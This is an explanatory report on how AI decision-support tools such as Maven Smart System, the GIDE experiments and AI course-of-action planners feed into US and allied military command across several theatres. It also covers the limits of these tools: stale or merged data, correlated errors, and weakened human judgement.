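# AI decision support for military commanders operating across several theatres at once

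## How command over several theatres works and where AI enters

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse information or recommend options to a person, who then decides. Armed forces use such systems to merge intelligence reports, find targets, draft plans and work out which ships and aircraft can reach a place in time. Much of the public debate about them concerns a single strike or war, but large powers often have forces operating in several theatres at once (a theatre is a large region in which one headquarters directs military operations). Their commanders draw on the same aircraft, munitions, satellites and transport, and compete for the attention of the same few people in the capital. Most of the public evidence on how AI is used in this setting is American, so this section begins with the American system of command.

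A brigade sent to one region is not available to the others, and in 2026 the US Army alone had commitments in several. Military Times' *A shifting landscape* (2026) tracks the Army's moves by region up to October. During the war with Iran, the United States extended a deployment of the 82nd Airborne Division in the Middle East to a full year. In August, Southern Command opened a standing headquarters to work with 18 partner countries against drug cartels and other criminal networks. In Europe, the Army cancelled an armoured brigade's deployment to Poland, and shortly afterwards the Pentagon announced that it was sending 5,000 troops there. New commands and restructuring also shifted emphasis towards the Americas and the Pacific.

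### Who commands, and who settles a dispute

The Defense Department lists 11 combatant commands, the headquarters through which the United States runs its forces in peace and war. Seven are responsible for a region: Africa Command, Central Command (CENTCOM, covering the Middle East and parts of Asia), European Command, Northern Command (defence of the homeland), Southern Command (Central and South America), Pacific Command (called INDOPACOM in many documents) and Space Command (space). The other four have a worldwide function. Transportation Command moves people and supplies, Cyber Command operates on computer networks, Special Operations Command oversees special forces, and Strategic Command deters strategic attack, especially nuclear attack. According to CENTCOM's website, regional commands work within clear boundaries, while functional commands work across them and provide the regional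 ones with specialised capabilities.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in December that senior officials were preparing to put Central, European and Africa Commands under a new International Command. There is no public sign that the Pentagon adopted the plan.

Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the body of federal law on the armed forces, authority runs from the president to the defence secretary, then directly to the commander of each combatant command. Congress established this chain of command in 1986. McInnis (2021), in *Defense Primer*, traces the reform to a series of failures, including the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, which many observers blamed on confusion over whether the military services or the combatant commanders were in charge.

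A commander controls only the forces assigned to the command, and Central Command describes itself as a headquarters with no permanently assigned units. Only the secretary can transfer an assigned force from one command to another, under procedures that the president approves. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, the secretary signs an order whenever forces cross a boundary between commands, sometimes many times a day, and the combatant commanders, the services and the Joint Staff all give their views.

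If Central Command and Pacific Command both want the same air-defence battery, neither commander can overrule the other. In *Form Follows Function*, a proposal for redrawing the commands from the Washington think tank CSIS, Simmons, Fernandes and Jensen write that only the secretary or the president can settle such a dispute, and that consensus is rare once a choice involves a trade-off. They add that a meeting of the Joint Chiefs often includes 11 combatant commanders, six service chiefs, the Chairman, the vice chairman and several senior staff officers, which leaves little room for discussion after everyone has commented.

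The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has the widest view of any officer. Another part of the U.S. Code's *Title 10* ranks the Chairman above all other officers but bars the Chairman from exercising military command over any of the armed forces. The Chairman's job is to advise, including on current operations and the transfer of forces among commands. The secretary may also ask the Chairman to oversee the combatant commands, but this does not authorize the Chairman to give them orders.

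### Global integration

The Pentagon uses the term "global integration" for weighing plans, forces and risks across all theatres together, but the idea is older than the term. In 1951, during the Korean War, Chairman Omar Bradley argued to the Senate that the Joint Chiefs could assess the risk of general war better than "any single theater commander". The Joint Chiefs of Staff web page *Global Integration* reproduces his testimony.

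Command over several theatres took its present form in the late 2010s under Chairman Joseph Dunford, who was interviewed for *Global Integration Seeks to Buy Leaders Decision Time, Increase ‘Speed of Relevance’* (Garamone, 2018). Planners had once assumed that a war would stay in its own theatre. The commander there listed what the fight would need, and Washington then balanced those needs against the other commands'. Dunford reversed the order, so that priorities came from the top and the commanders refined them. In his example, a plan for war in Korea would come with a supporting plan for every other combatant commander, because resources around the world would start to move as soon as Korea became the main effort. From the first day, the Chairman would also have to deal with Northern Command about missile defence of the United States, with Cyber Command about attacks on networks and with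 Strategic Command about nuclear deterrence.

Commands need this coordination largely because forces are scarce. National Defense University's *Global integration* (2020), a briefing paper for senior officers on a military course, predicted that demand for forces would exceed the available inventory "for the foreseeable future". A later paper in the same series, National Defense University's *Global Military Integration* (2024), says the Joint Staff uses regular integration meetings at several levels, teams drawn from different staff branches, and a written method for analysing risk. The Chairman uses these to guide coordination between commands, but the secretary still decides how to divide scarce forces.

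Other powers organise their commands differently. China has had five theatre commands since 2016 (Eastern, Southern, Western, Northern and Central), all under the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's highest military body. They cover China and its surroundings rather than the whole globe, so disputes over forces are mostly between neighbouring commands. NATO's forces belong to its member states, whose governments must agree to provide them, so disputes over scarce units have to be negotiated between governments. The leadership of NATO's headquarters is also negotiable. Deutschlandfunk's *Rückzug der USA* (2026) relayed news agency reports that Washington would hand the leadership of NATO's southern command in Naples to Italy and that of its northern command in Norfolk, Virginia, to Britain. In return, the United States would take over three commands for air, sea and land forces,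 which rank slightly lower but have considerable responsibility in an actual operation.

### Three positions that AI can serve

A commander in one theatre wants to know what is happening there and how to respond. Software for these commanders merges sensor reports, proposes targets and compares courses of action, which are worked-out options for carrying out a mission. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for merging military data, built by Palantir. Advice at this level is weak because it considers only one theatre. Firing forty interceptor missiles tonight may be sound for the Middle East but leave too few for the Pacific, and a system that holds only Middle Eastern data cannot account for that shortage.

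A worldwide functional command supplies many theatres and has no region of its own to defend. Simmons, Fernandes and Jensen want Transportation Command to stay independent for this reason. The other commands argue from their own priorities, while Transportation Command provides what they call "the hard math" of what can arrive where, by when, and what must wait. Software is well suited to these calculations because someone can check the answers against the available aircraft and time. In its review of AI decision support, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about how people will interact, for which neither accurate models nor directly observed data exist.

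The president and the defence secretary sit above both, advised by the Chairman. They must decide which risks to accept, and in which part of the world. AI can help them compare those risks, but much of the information comes from the commands below, increasingly through the commands' own software. If one theatre's system overstates a threat, the error reaches national leaders through that command's reports. National leaders also make the most predictions of the kind that CSET considers least reliable.

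### From detection to decision

A satellite might detect missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst or a program identifies the vehicles and matches the image with other evidence, such as intercepted signals. The result goes onto the common operating picture, a shared display of where forces are and what is happening. Intelligence officers judge what the move means. Planners draft courses of action, other staff check whether each is lawful and feasible, and the commander deliberates and chooses. Decision time runs from detection to choice. If the chosen option needs forces that belong to another command, the other commands and the services then comment, the Chairman gives advice, and the secretary must sign an order. Faster image analysis in the theatre does not by itself shorten this additional process.

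In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) divide the handling of a target into designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving it, and note that militaries could use decision support at every stage. Decision support software long predates AI. A traditional program might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed by a fixed formula, so the same inputs always produce the same answer. An AI system extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data. It adapts better to varied material, but even specialists may struggle to trace how it got from input to output. CSET warns that AI systems are also prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, which is a practical concern for any force that wants to move a system from one theatre to another.

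All of these systems are advisory, unlike an autonomous weapon, which selects targets and applies force without further human intervention once a person has activated it. A simple way to tell whether a system advises or acts is to ask what happens if nobody responds to its output. Nothing happens if the system is advisory, whereas a system that acts still launches the missile or sends the order. The distinction does not depend on how capable the software is, so a crude automatic gun counts as a system that acts, while a very capable language model that drafts a campaign plan is advisory as long as a person has to approve the plan before it has any effect.

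An officer who approves an AI recommendation without the time or means to question it still formally makes the decision, but has lost much of their real control over it. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens the person's judgement, and they found many instances in which it appears to weaken that judgement.

### Caine's "global risk algorithm"

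On 10 September 2025 General Dan Caine, who had become Chairman of the Joint Chiefs that April, told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that before 10 a.m. the previous day his team had been dealing with one issue each in Europe, the Pacific, the Western Hemisphere and the Middle East. DefenseScoop's *Joint Chiefs chairman wants ‘global risk algorithm’ to help measure threats worldwide* (2025) reported the remarks. Caine did not identify the issues, but that week's news gives a fair idea of the workload. Israel had struck Hamas officials in Qatar, Russian drones had entered Poland, and the United States was moving personnel and ships towards Latin America.

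Caine's answer was a "global risk algorithm", a calculation made up of "many, many variables, and not all equally weighted". He gave no formula. The simplest reading would be a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where each r is the estimated risk in one theatre and each w is how much that theatre matters. Even this toy version runs into trouble. The weights are not facts that a machine could discover. How much a crisis near Taiwan should count against one in the Persian Gulf is a question of national priorities, and it belongs to the president and the secretary. Nor do the risks stand still while someone adds them up. An aircraft carrier that leaves the Pacific for the Gulf may lower one term and raise another, so a useful algorithm would need a model of how every move changes every theatre, including how rivals respond. That is prediction about human interaction again, and CSET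 adds that data about war is scarce to begin with.

People already make a slow version of this calculation. The U.S. Code requires the Chairman to prepare a risk assessment every year, sorted by category and level, with a definition of what the Chairman judges to be "significant" risk. Caine was in effect asking for something that could keep up with events over a single morning. He said that his team already used AI to "see and sense those risks", and DefenseScoop's account of his remarks mentions artificial general intelligence, a label for AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The article doesn't name any system or report how well one performs, so it is better evidence of Caine's aims than of the tools his team already has.

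He wanted two conflicting things from the technology. He wanted it to warn of unintended escalation, and to help him create "multiple simultaneous dilemmas" for adversaries, so that their leaders would have to deal with several problems at once, as he did.

### What the public can and cannot know

The law on who may decide is public, but most of the documents that put it into practice are not. The Unified Command Plan, which sets each combatant command's missions and boundaries, is classified. So is the Chairman's instruction on global integration, which outsiders know mainly through the unclassified portions in the National Defense University's 2020 paper. Congress receives the annual risk assessment in classified form with an unclassified summary. Outsiders can therefore establish who had the authority to move a force, but they can seldom find out what a particular AI system contributed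 to the decision.

Performance figures need care for a different reason. Many of them come from the bodies that run the programmes. Garamone's article, an early example, reports that the Joint Staff, with help from the Pentagon's innovation unit, had begun using AI and other analytics to track the location, capabilities and readiness of major forces around the world, and that work that once took weeks now took seconds. The improvement is plausible because the older process was largely manual, but the department's own news service published the figure without describing any test. The figure also covers only finding out what forces exist, which is far short of deciding where to send them.

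Independent researchers have trouble establishing how these systems work and are used. Nadibaidze and colleagues found it hard to determine which technologies particular systems contain and, without privileged access, what part the software played in any given use of force. They treat the reports they collected as signs of a trend rather than a definitive description.

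## How information from several theatres reaches one screen

Maven Smart System is a partial exception to this secrecy. Palantir and the Pentagon have demonstrated it in public, the journalist Katrina Manson has interviewed many of the people behind it, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* combines this material with unpublished Palantir documentation. The name "Maven" refers both to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that develops AI for tasks such as recognising vehicles in drone video, and to Maven Smart System, the platform on which people see the results.

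*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) traces Maven's spread from one Army corps to every combatant command by early 2026. The corps's first experiment with it, in August 2020, did not go especially well. A senior Pentagon research official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The war with Iran drove much of that growth. Terrill reports in Military Times that about 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training event, and that a new licence has opened it to every Marine command since October. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

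### A report's path through Maven

Suppose a satellite over the western Pacific photographs eight missile launchers on a road, and an allied liaison officer reports "about ten trucks" in the same district. Real records like these go through the steps below.

The platform first has to take in the records. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents, often in formats that suit only one system. Analysts used to read such material on separate terminals and retype what mattered. GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, a 2025 review by the audit office of the US Congress, calls this "swivel chair" analysis. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that people had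 spent 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it. Direct connections remove much of the retyping and the errors that come with it. But they also limit what gets through, because a record has a field for the liaison officer's count but perhaps not for the officer's doubts about it.

The software then matches records to real objects using an ontology, a model of the things an armed force deals with (units, vehicles, bases, missions) and how they relate. Gustave (2026), the chief data officer at NATO's military headquarters, describes NATO's version in *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*. It sits between the raw data and the applications that people use. Gustave also lists ways AI can clean the data. It can convert litres and gallons to one unit, remove duplicate entries for vehicles counted in two reports, link different databases' names for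 the same unit, and flag a truck that appears to be travelling at 500 miles an hour. It can also fill in missing values from past patterns, for example by estimating fuel use from speed and terrain.

Several of these steps turn an uncertain judgement into a single answer. The eight launchers and the "about ten trucks" may be one miscounted unit or two units on neighbouring roads. Once the software merges them, later users see one object with one count and can't tell that there may be about eighteen vehicles. An estimated fuel figure looks like a measured one unless the display marks the difference. Gustave calls one product of this process a "single version of the truth". Commanders want that, but it makes a bad match hard to notice. The slides include a tool for tracing data back to its origin, but somebody has to suspect a mistake before using it.

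Automated detection adds objects that no person has reported. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and put a yellow box around each potential target for a person to review. People can't search all of this imagery by eye. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Reviewers are likely to pay very little attention to anything without a box. They can catch a false box much more easily than a missing one, because finding a missed target means searching the unmarked imagery.

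A detector can also fail when it moves to a new theatre. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a classifier trained on European or winter scenes that then has to find tanks in a desert. Another may have been trained on sharp images when only blurred ones are available in combat. The confidence score beside a detection is a poor safeguard because a classifier can give a wrong detection a high score.

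The results appear on a shared map that updates live. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a detected target and compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike in the same interface. Officers in different buildings can now discuss the same symbol, but the map tends not to show how it was produced. In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), an official said that before allies use an AI product, they need to know whose model produced it, what training data and assumptions were used, and the level of confidence. A map with all of that beside every symbol would be unreadable, so designers have to choose what to leave out.

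Large language models, which learn from text to answer questions and write, are the last step. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that they can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time, help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, and suggest courses of action. Other tools in the platform answer questions about documents users upload. Pentagon officials say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, and the Marine Corps now files its situation reports through a Maven application instead of by hand. A senior commander may therefore read a model's one-paragraph summary that saves hours but omits nearly all the detail in the original reports, which nobody on the staff has read in full.

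### From the operator to the president

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee on 14 May 2026 that Maven provided a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from the forward-deployed operator to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the president (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He said hundreds of people used shared resources at the same time. Stanley runs the office responsible for Maven and was describing its work in the war with Iran. His testimony is good evidence that people at every level could open the same platform during a war in one theatre, but it does not establish that the president could see the Middle East, Europe and the Pacific together, with equally good data on each.

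Stanley's later remarks suggest that an important part of that wider view was missing. At a conference in September, Stanley said that the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at understanding its entire data architecture or connecting its supply chains. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that Stanley also said that month that the war had shown the Pentagon needed a better view of its munitions inventory. A leader choosing between theatres needs to see that inventory more than another potential target on the screen.

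European Command has gone furthest in rebuilding its headquarters around Maven. Its Decision Advantage Environment, developed with Stanley's office, turns Maven into an AI-powered command system that replaces the older common operating picture. Stanley called it "the gold standard for cross-directorate and cross-domain collaboration", meaning collaboration between branches of a headquarters staff, such as intelligence and logistics, and across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The praise is for joining up work within one command, not across theatres. European Command and Stanley's office also built Sky Blue and Koravai. The United States, NATO and the European Union use Sky Blue to coordinate training and security assistance for Ukraine, and Koravai is a shared register of the weapons, training and supplies involved.

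Elsewhere the commands have built their own tools. In 2025 GAO listed separate data projects at eight of them, including Pacific Command's Joint Fires Network for planning strikes, an AI decision support system at Northern Command and a logistics dashboard at Transportation Command. Several commands could not explain how their projects fitted the Pentagon's overall plan for connecting its forces. Maven has since replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems, according to Stanley, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Work with allies in the Pacific has taken longer. In October 2026, *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network* (Williams, 2026) described the Army and its partners there as still moving closer to a single-screen system.

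The networks that such screens run on can now also be supported from another theatre. Lawrence (2026), in *Before Iran war, Army NETCOM transferred network and C2 services between theaters*, reports that before the war the Army's network command moved digital services from one theatre to another for the first time, to back up the Army's hub in the Middle East. The network command's commander wanted the theatre in crisis to concentrate on the crisis while others kept the network running. This frees staff where they are most needed, but a fault in the supporting theatre could now affect the one that is fighting.

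### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

The Pentagon's longest-running effort to share data among commands is a series of trials called the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE). Northern Command held the first in December 2020, a digital table-top exercise with Southern, Pacific, Transportation and Strategic Commands. The participants worked on AI alerts that would warn several commands of movements by a major rival. Leaders from all 11 commands took part in the second, on 22 and 23 March 2021. They tried three decision aids, named Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia, in a worldwide scenario against two rivals of nearly equal strength, alongside a live flying exercise (U.S. Northern Command, 2021). The second experiment is one of the few public trials that clearly involved several theatres at once, but the announcement includes no measure of whether decisions improved. General Glen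 VanHerck, who led Northern Command, considered it a success that every command had worked in one shared environment.

The third experiment, in July 2021, also included 11 commands and simulated a rival threatening supply routes such as the Panama Canal. It produced the series' best-known claim. According to Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment*, VanHerck said that AI had shortened the commander's decision cycle from days to minutes in some instances. He gave a narrower example, in which software counts the cars in a car park at a site linked to a rival over time. If the number changes by more than a set amount, the software alerts staff, who point another sensor at the site. VanHerck said that in the past an analyst might not have looked at the image.

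The "minutes" in this example are the time it takes to notice a change. VanHerck did not say how long commanders then took to choose a response, how many alerts were false or how many real changes the software missed. He also described the benefit as days of advance warning, which would give a commander more time to decide.

In 2022 the deputy defence secretary gave the experiment series to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments* (Dietlin, 2023) described the relaunch as the department's first joint, globally integrated experiment on such a scale, although Northern Command had brought all 11 commands together two years earlier. The new series soon produced what officials called a "minimum viable capability" for connecting the force. DefenseScoop reported that one of them told a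 think-tank audience it was "largely a connection of existing capabilities".

GIDE 9, which ended in March 2024, had the most careful design that the Pentagon has described. Moving supplies and support units can take a large staff hundreds of hours, much of it spent finding out who has what. In a trial with several combatant commands, one team of officers did this work with an AI tool and another used the traditional process. Assessors did not know which team had produced which results. The experiment's director, Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, said on a webcast that generative AI was "proving to have a lot of value" for certain uses, Breaking Defense reported. He wanted staff to treat its output as a first draft and check it against the sources. His team was still reviewing the feedback at the time, and no scores, sample size or error counts have appeared in public since.

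The tool relied on a "data mesh", which leaves each command's databases where they are and adds connections and a catalogue. One command could then see live data from another that it previously could not see at all. The team also tried keeping a copy of all vital data at every node of the mesh, so that a unit could keep fighting if an enemy cut its links. This is a practical worry. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war.

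After GIDE 13, in April 2025, officials left some data mesh nodes in the Pacific for operational use. An internal document quoted in DefenseScoop's *CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes Indo-Pacom after major exercise* (2025) described this as progress towards a two-way, real-time flow of data between front-line units and senior decision-makers. The decision to leave the nodes in place is stronger evidence of their usefulness than a press release, but there is no public record of how well they have performed. MeriTalk reported that the CDAO then started GIDE X, a set of smaller experiments on the integration problems that stop operators from making full use of the tools.

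CDAO's web page *CJADC2* describes GIDE as a quarterly series with teams from all 11 commands and from allies, but gives no results. GAO, whose auditors interviewed officials from every combatant command, counted twelve events by April 2025. Each focused on a particular mission or part of the world, so they can't all be counted as tests across several theatres. One of the series' three themes was closer to the problem national leaders face, because it included tools for understanding global risk rather than the risk in one region.

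The most concrete gain GAO describes is the merger of two large data systems. Central Command's planners used to collect operational and logistics information separately and combine it in slides. They can now see immediately whether a course of action will run into supply problems, and other commands have adopted the same capability. GAO also found that the organisers did not share their lessons widely, so other units have to solve the same problems again.

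### NATO and coalitions

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, meaning that it met the headquarters' requirements. NATO's security board separately approved it for use on the alliance's classified network. The system can run models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

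Maven's largest public test was an exercise in spring 2026. Staff from every headquarters in Allied Command Operations and from all 32 member states took part, and the exercise focused on coordination across several areas of operations, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 concludes* (2026). It was NATO's nearest equivalent to a test over several theatres. But the general in charge of the centre named only two of the functions tested, automated scripting and the responses of the opposing force. Both help organisers run an exercise, so they don't show how well Maven served the commanders taking part.

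In a coalition, each member attaches its own conditions to the data it provides. According to CSET's September 2026 study *Coalition Operations*, staff have tracked these conditions in "enormous spreadsheets". Maven can attach them to the data itself. An officer on NATO's Maven team told SIGNAL Media, in *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, that if a country marks an image "not for targeting", a tag keeps the image out of the targeting screens. Nobody then has to remember the restriction. But a wrong tag could hide an important image from every planner, and no one would have a reason to look for it.

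CSET concludes that the main obstacles to coalition use are political or bureaucratic. Governments restrict what they share, and some now want AI that does not depend on American companies. A NATO admiral told Janes that the alliance was only "at the foothills" of understanding what Maven could do, and had to be careful about how data went in and came out.

### Where the shared picture fails

Some of the most useful data never reaches the platform. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined ammunition supply for Army artillery and the planning of air strikes, and found that the hardest part of both was getting data about a force's own units. Units keep much of this data in spreadsheets and slides, each in its own way. In their example, a planning tool finds two F-35s that can each carry two of the required missiles, and two pilots who are free to fly. Only the squadron has the record of whether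 the pilots are qualified to use that missile, so someone has to ask. A staff comparing three theatres would have to ask three times as often. As a result, the screen can show an enemy's launchers in more detail than the force's own capacity to respond.

Classification keeps other data apart. GAO called overly restrictive classification a significant hindrance, and the officials it interviewed knew of nobody working on a solution. The leaders of the effort to connect the commands said the problem was beyond their remit. Software that combines data at different levels of secrecy has to control access item by item, so two officers in different theatres can open the same map and see different objects on it. This protects intelligence sources, but each officer may assume the other can see everything they are discussing.

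Old data is harder to notice than missing data. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* warns that without good access and sharing, decisions could rest on old or irrelevant data. When one map covers several theatres, the age of the data can vary from place to place. If positions in the Middle East refresh every minute but a report from the Pacific arrives every six hours, a Pacific ship sailing at 20 knots could be 120 nautical miles from its symbol by the next report, yet the symbol would look just as current as the ones in the Gulf. Keeping copies at every node makes the problem worse when links fail, because a unit that loses contact keeps using the last data it received. However, shared data does solve an older problem. When commands exchange target lists as spreadsheets and slides, they can end up working from different versions, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco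 warn that such errors risk killing civilians or friendly troops.

Summaries can also hide disagreement. Suppose European Command's analysts think a rival's troop movements are an exercise, Pacific Command's analysts see preparations for war, and Strategic Command's analysts find too little evidence to judge. A language model summarizing these views in one sentence might write "a moderate risk of conflict", which none of the three commands believes. The president would learn more from being told about the disagreement, which may exist because one command has evidence that the others lack. Strohmeyer's footnotes would let a reader check the claims in a summary, but wouldn't reveal a view that the summary omits.

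### One error in every theatre

Commands that use the same software may also make the same mistakes. Maven's language tools long ran on models from a single company, Anthropic. The Pentagon ordered those models removed over a contract dispute, and a senior official later said that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would not be again. Officials had already told GAO that they were concerned about becoming locked in to one contractor's AI software.

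Nobody has published the rate at which these systems fail together, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Three theatres each have a system that misses a certain kind of deception 5% of the time. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%,

which is one case in 8,000. If a single shared flaw causes all the misses, the three systems fail together and the figure approaches 5%, or one case in 20. That is 400 times higher. A small overlap already does most of the damage. If the shared flaw accounts for just one of each system's five percentage points and the remaining misses are independent, all three systems miss about 1% of cases, some 80 times the independent figure.

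The factor of 400 assumes that one correct system is enough to raise the alarm. A cautious national staff might wait until two of the three agree. Independent systems would then fail in 0.725% of cases, and a fully shared flaw would make failure about seven times as likely. A staff that acts on any single alarm, however, would respond to up to three times as many false alarms from three independent systems as from one. A shared flaw is most dangerous when leaders treat agreement as confirmation. Three commands that report the same thing may all have made the same mistake, or may all be repeating a single original report.

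Complete separation would lose the main benefit of a shared picture, which is that commands can check one another's evidence. Decoy launchers may fool every sensor in the Pacific, but they are less convincing if European Command can see the real ones on a railway thousands of miles to the west. A rival would have to keep its deception consistent across several regions. Commands could keep this benefit without all relying on the same model if they pooled their observations but analysed them with different software and separate teams. This would take more computing power and staff.

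The Pentagon's plans are a small step in this direction. Stanley described regional computing centres that would tune models to local data, for example to recognise equipment in the Pacific or understand dialects in messages intercepted in the Middle East. The centres belong to a programme called AI Arsenal, for which the Pentagon was still seeking money from Congress in September, according to Harper. Tuning should reduce errors when a model processes data on unfamiliar equipment or speech, but it may not make the theatres' errors independent, because models tuned from the same original can share its weaknesses.

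## How AI drafts plans and when it begins to act

According to Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), a theatre-level plan can take up to two years, and even small changes take months. Scale AI builds planning software, so it has an interest in stressing the delay, but Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) also describes planning as slow, largely because staff must first gather data from incompatible systems.

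AI planning tools take over parts of this work. Staff enter the commander's intent (a statement of what the operation should achieve) and the limits on it, such as the forces available. A language model drafts several courses of action. Other programs check each draft for weaknesses, and a simulation plays it out against an enemy and scores it. Staff then revise or discard the drafts. Many of these programs are agents, AI programs that carry out a task in several steps and use other software to do it.

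### COA-GPT, an early example

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), of the US Army's research laboratory, described an early system for drafting plans in *COA-GPT*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a mission to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. They also gave it a description of the terrain, the position of every unit and short excerpts from military doctrine on ways to attack and defend. The model then ordered each of the 16 friendly units either to move to a point and fight anything in its way or to attack a particular enemy unit.

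A person viewed the plan as a map with a short summary, then typed corrections. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used the same two corrections every time. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation unit. The second was to send only the scout unit to one of the bridges and split most of the remaining force between the two enemy artillery units. The researchers ran five plans ten times each in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. A plan gained ten points for every unit that advanced over a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for every retreat over a bridge and every friendly unit lost.

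The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4% below an expert human player on average. It beat older AI systems, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. But COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each unit followed its opening order to the end, while the human expert and the older systems could adjust throughout the battle. The scoring partly hides these losses, since a plan that destroys ten enemy units and loses ten of its own scores zero, the same as a plan that destroys and loses none.

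### Critics, scores and simulated enemies

Newer designs divide the work among more programs. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a South Korean design that follows the stages of army planning. A language model reads the order from the higher headquarters and extracts the task, its purpose, any further tasks it implies and constraints such as a river across the route. Other models build a map of the enemy. To keep guesses distinct from sightings, the map uses solid lines for units that sensors have found and dashed lines for units that the software only expects to be there, based on enemy doctrine and the terrain.

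The system then drafts several friendly courses of action and wargames them against the enemy's most likely one. It gives the commander a comparison of their probability of success, expected losses and reliability, with reasons. The commander keeps final authority. Park and colleagues have not yet tested the design in simulation.

How criticism and scoring can work is clearer in a small benchmark from Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*. Five programs, specialising in manoeuvre, intelligence, cyber operations, supply and protection, each propose a plan. Programs playing the enemy produce four replies to each proposal. An adjudicator then gives every plan a score,

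S = 0.45Q + 0.25D + 0.10V − 0.20P,

where Q is the plan's estimated quality, D is its fit with doctrine, V is how much it adds to the variety of the set, and P is the pressure from the strongest enemy reply. The two best plans get extra actions meant to counter that reply, and the highest score wins.

The weights can decide which plan scores highest. Suppose a bold plan has Q = 0.8 and P = 0.9, a cautious one has Q = 0.6 and P = 0.3, and both have D = 0.8 and V = 0.5. The bold plan scores 0.43 and the cautious one 0.46. If the designers had given enemy pressure (P) a weight of 0.10 instead of 0.20, the bold plan would have won by 0.52 to 0.49. A commander who sees only the winning plan cannot tell that the result depended on the weight the designers chose.

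Vidra and colleagues ran 50 invented scenarios. When the enemy could pick the best of eight replies instead of having only one, the friendly side's win rate fell from 92% to 82%. The adjudicator chose a revised plan in 76% of scenarios, but the revisions did not measurably reduce the pressure from the enemy. The programs were simple random samplers that used no language model, so the result is a reason for caution in how plans are evaluated but provides little evidence of how good current AI planners are.

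Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, tested a fuller system at Zhengzhou University in China, using a simulated air attack on a defended target. A Pathfinder agent proposes routes, and an Analyst estimates each route's chance of success, losses and time. A Planner then assigns actions to bombers and fighters. A Validator, which follows fixed rules, checks the plan for errors such as an impossible use of ammunition and sends any back to the Planner to fix. The plan then faces a simulated enemy that predicts where the bombers will go and shifts its defences. The system's plans succeeded in 61% of runs, compared with 49% for those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next best. Dividing the work helped, at least in a two-dimensional simulation of one battle.

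### Thunderforge

The best-known American planning project is Thunderforge. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a prototype contract, for an undisclosed sum, to build it with Microsoft and the defence company Anduril. Pacific Command and European Command were the first users. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the initial versions were to help develop campaigns, make strategic assessments and allocate resources across a theatre. The Pentagon wanted software that could summarise large volumes of information, draft plans and orders, and run automated wargames. It intended to extend the system to other combatant commands if it worked.

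Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge within weeks, in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, where headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. In the first half, in early April, staff used AI tools that were already available. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reports that Thunderforge was to be added in the second half, in May, to assess courses of action using modelling and simulation. Its source, Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, hoped that later tools would also help staff understand how a fight was going. The exercise covered a single theatre, and no results are public.

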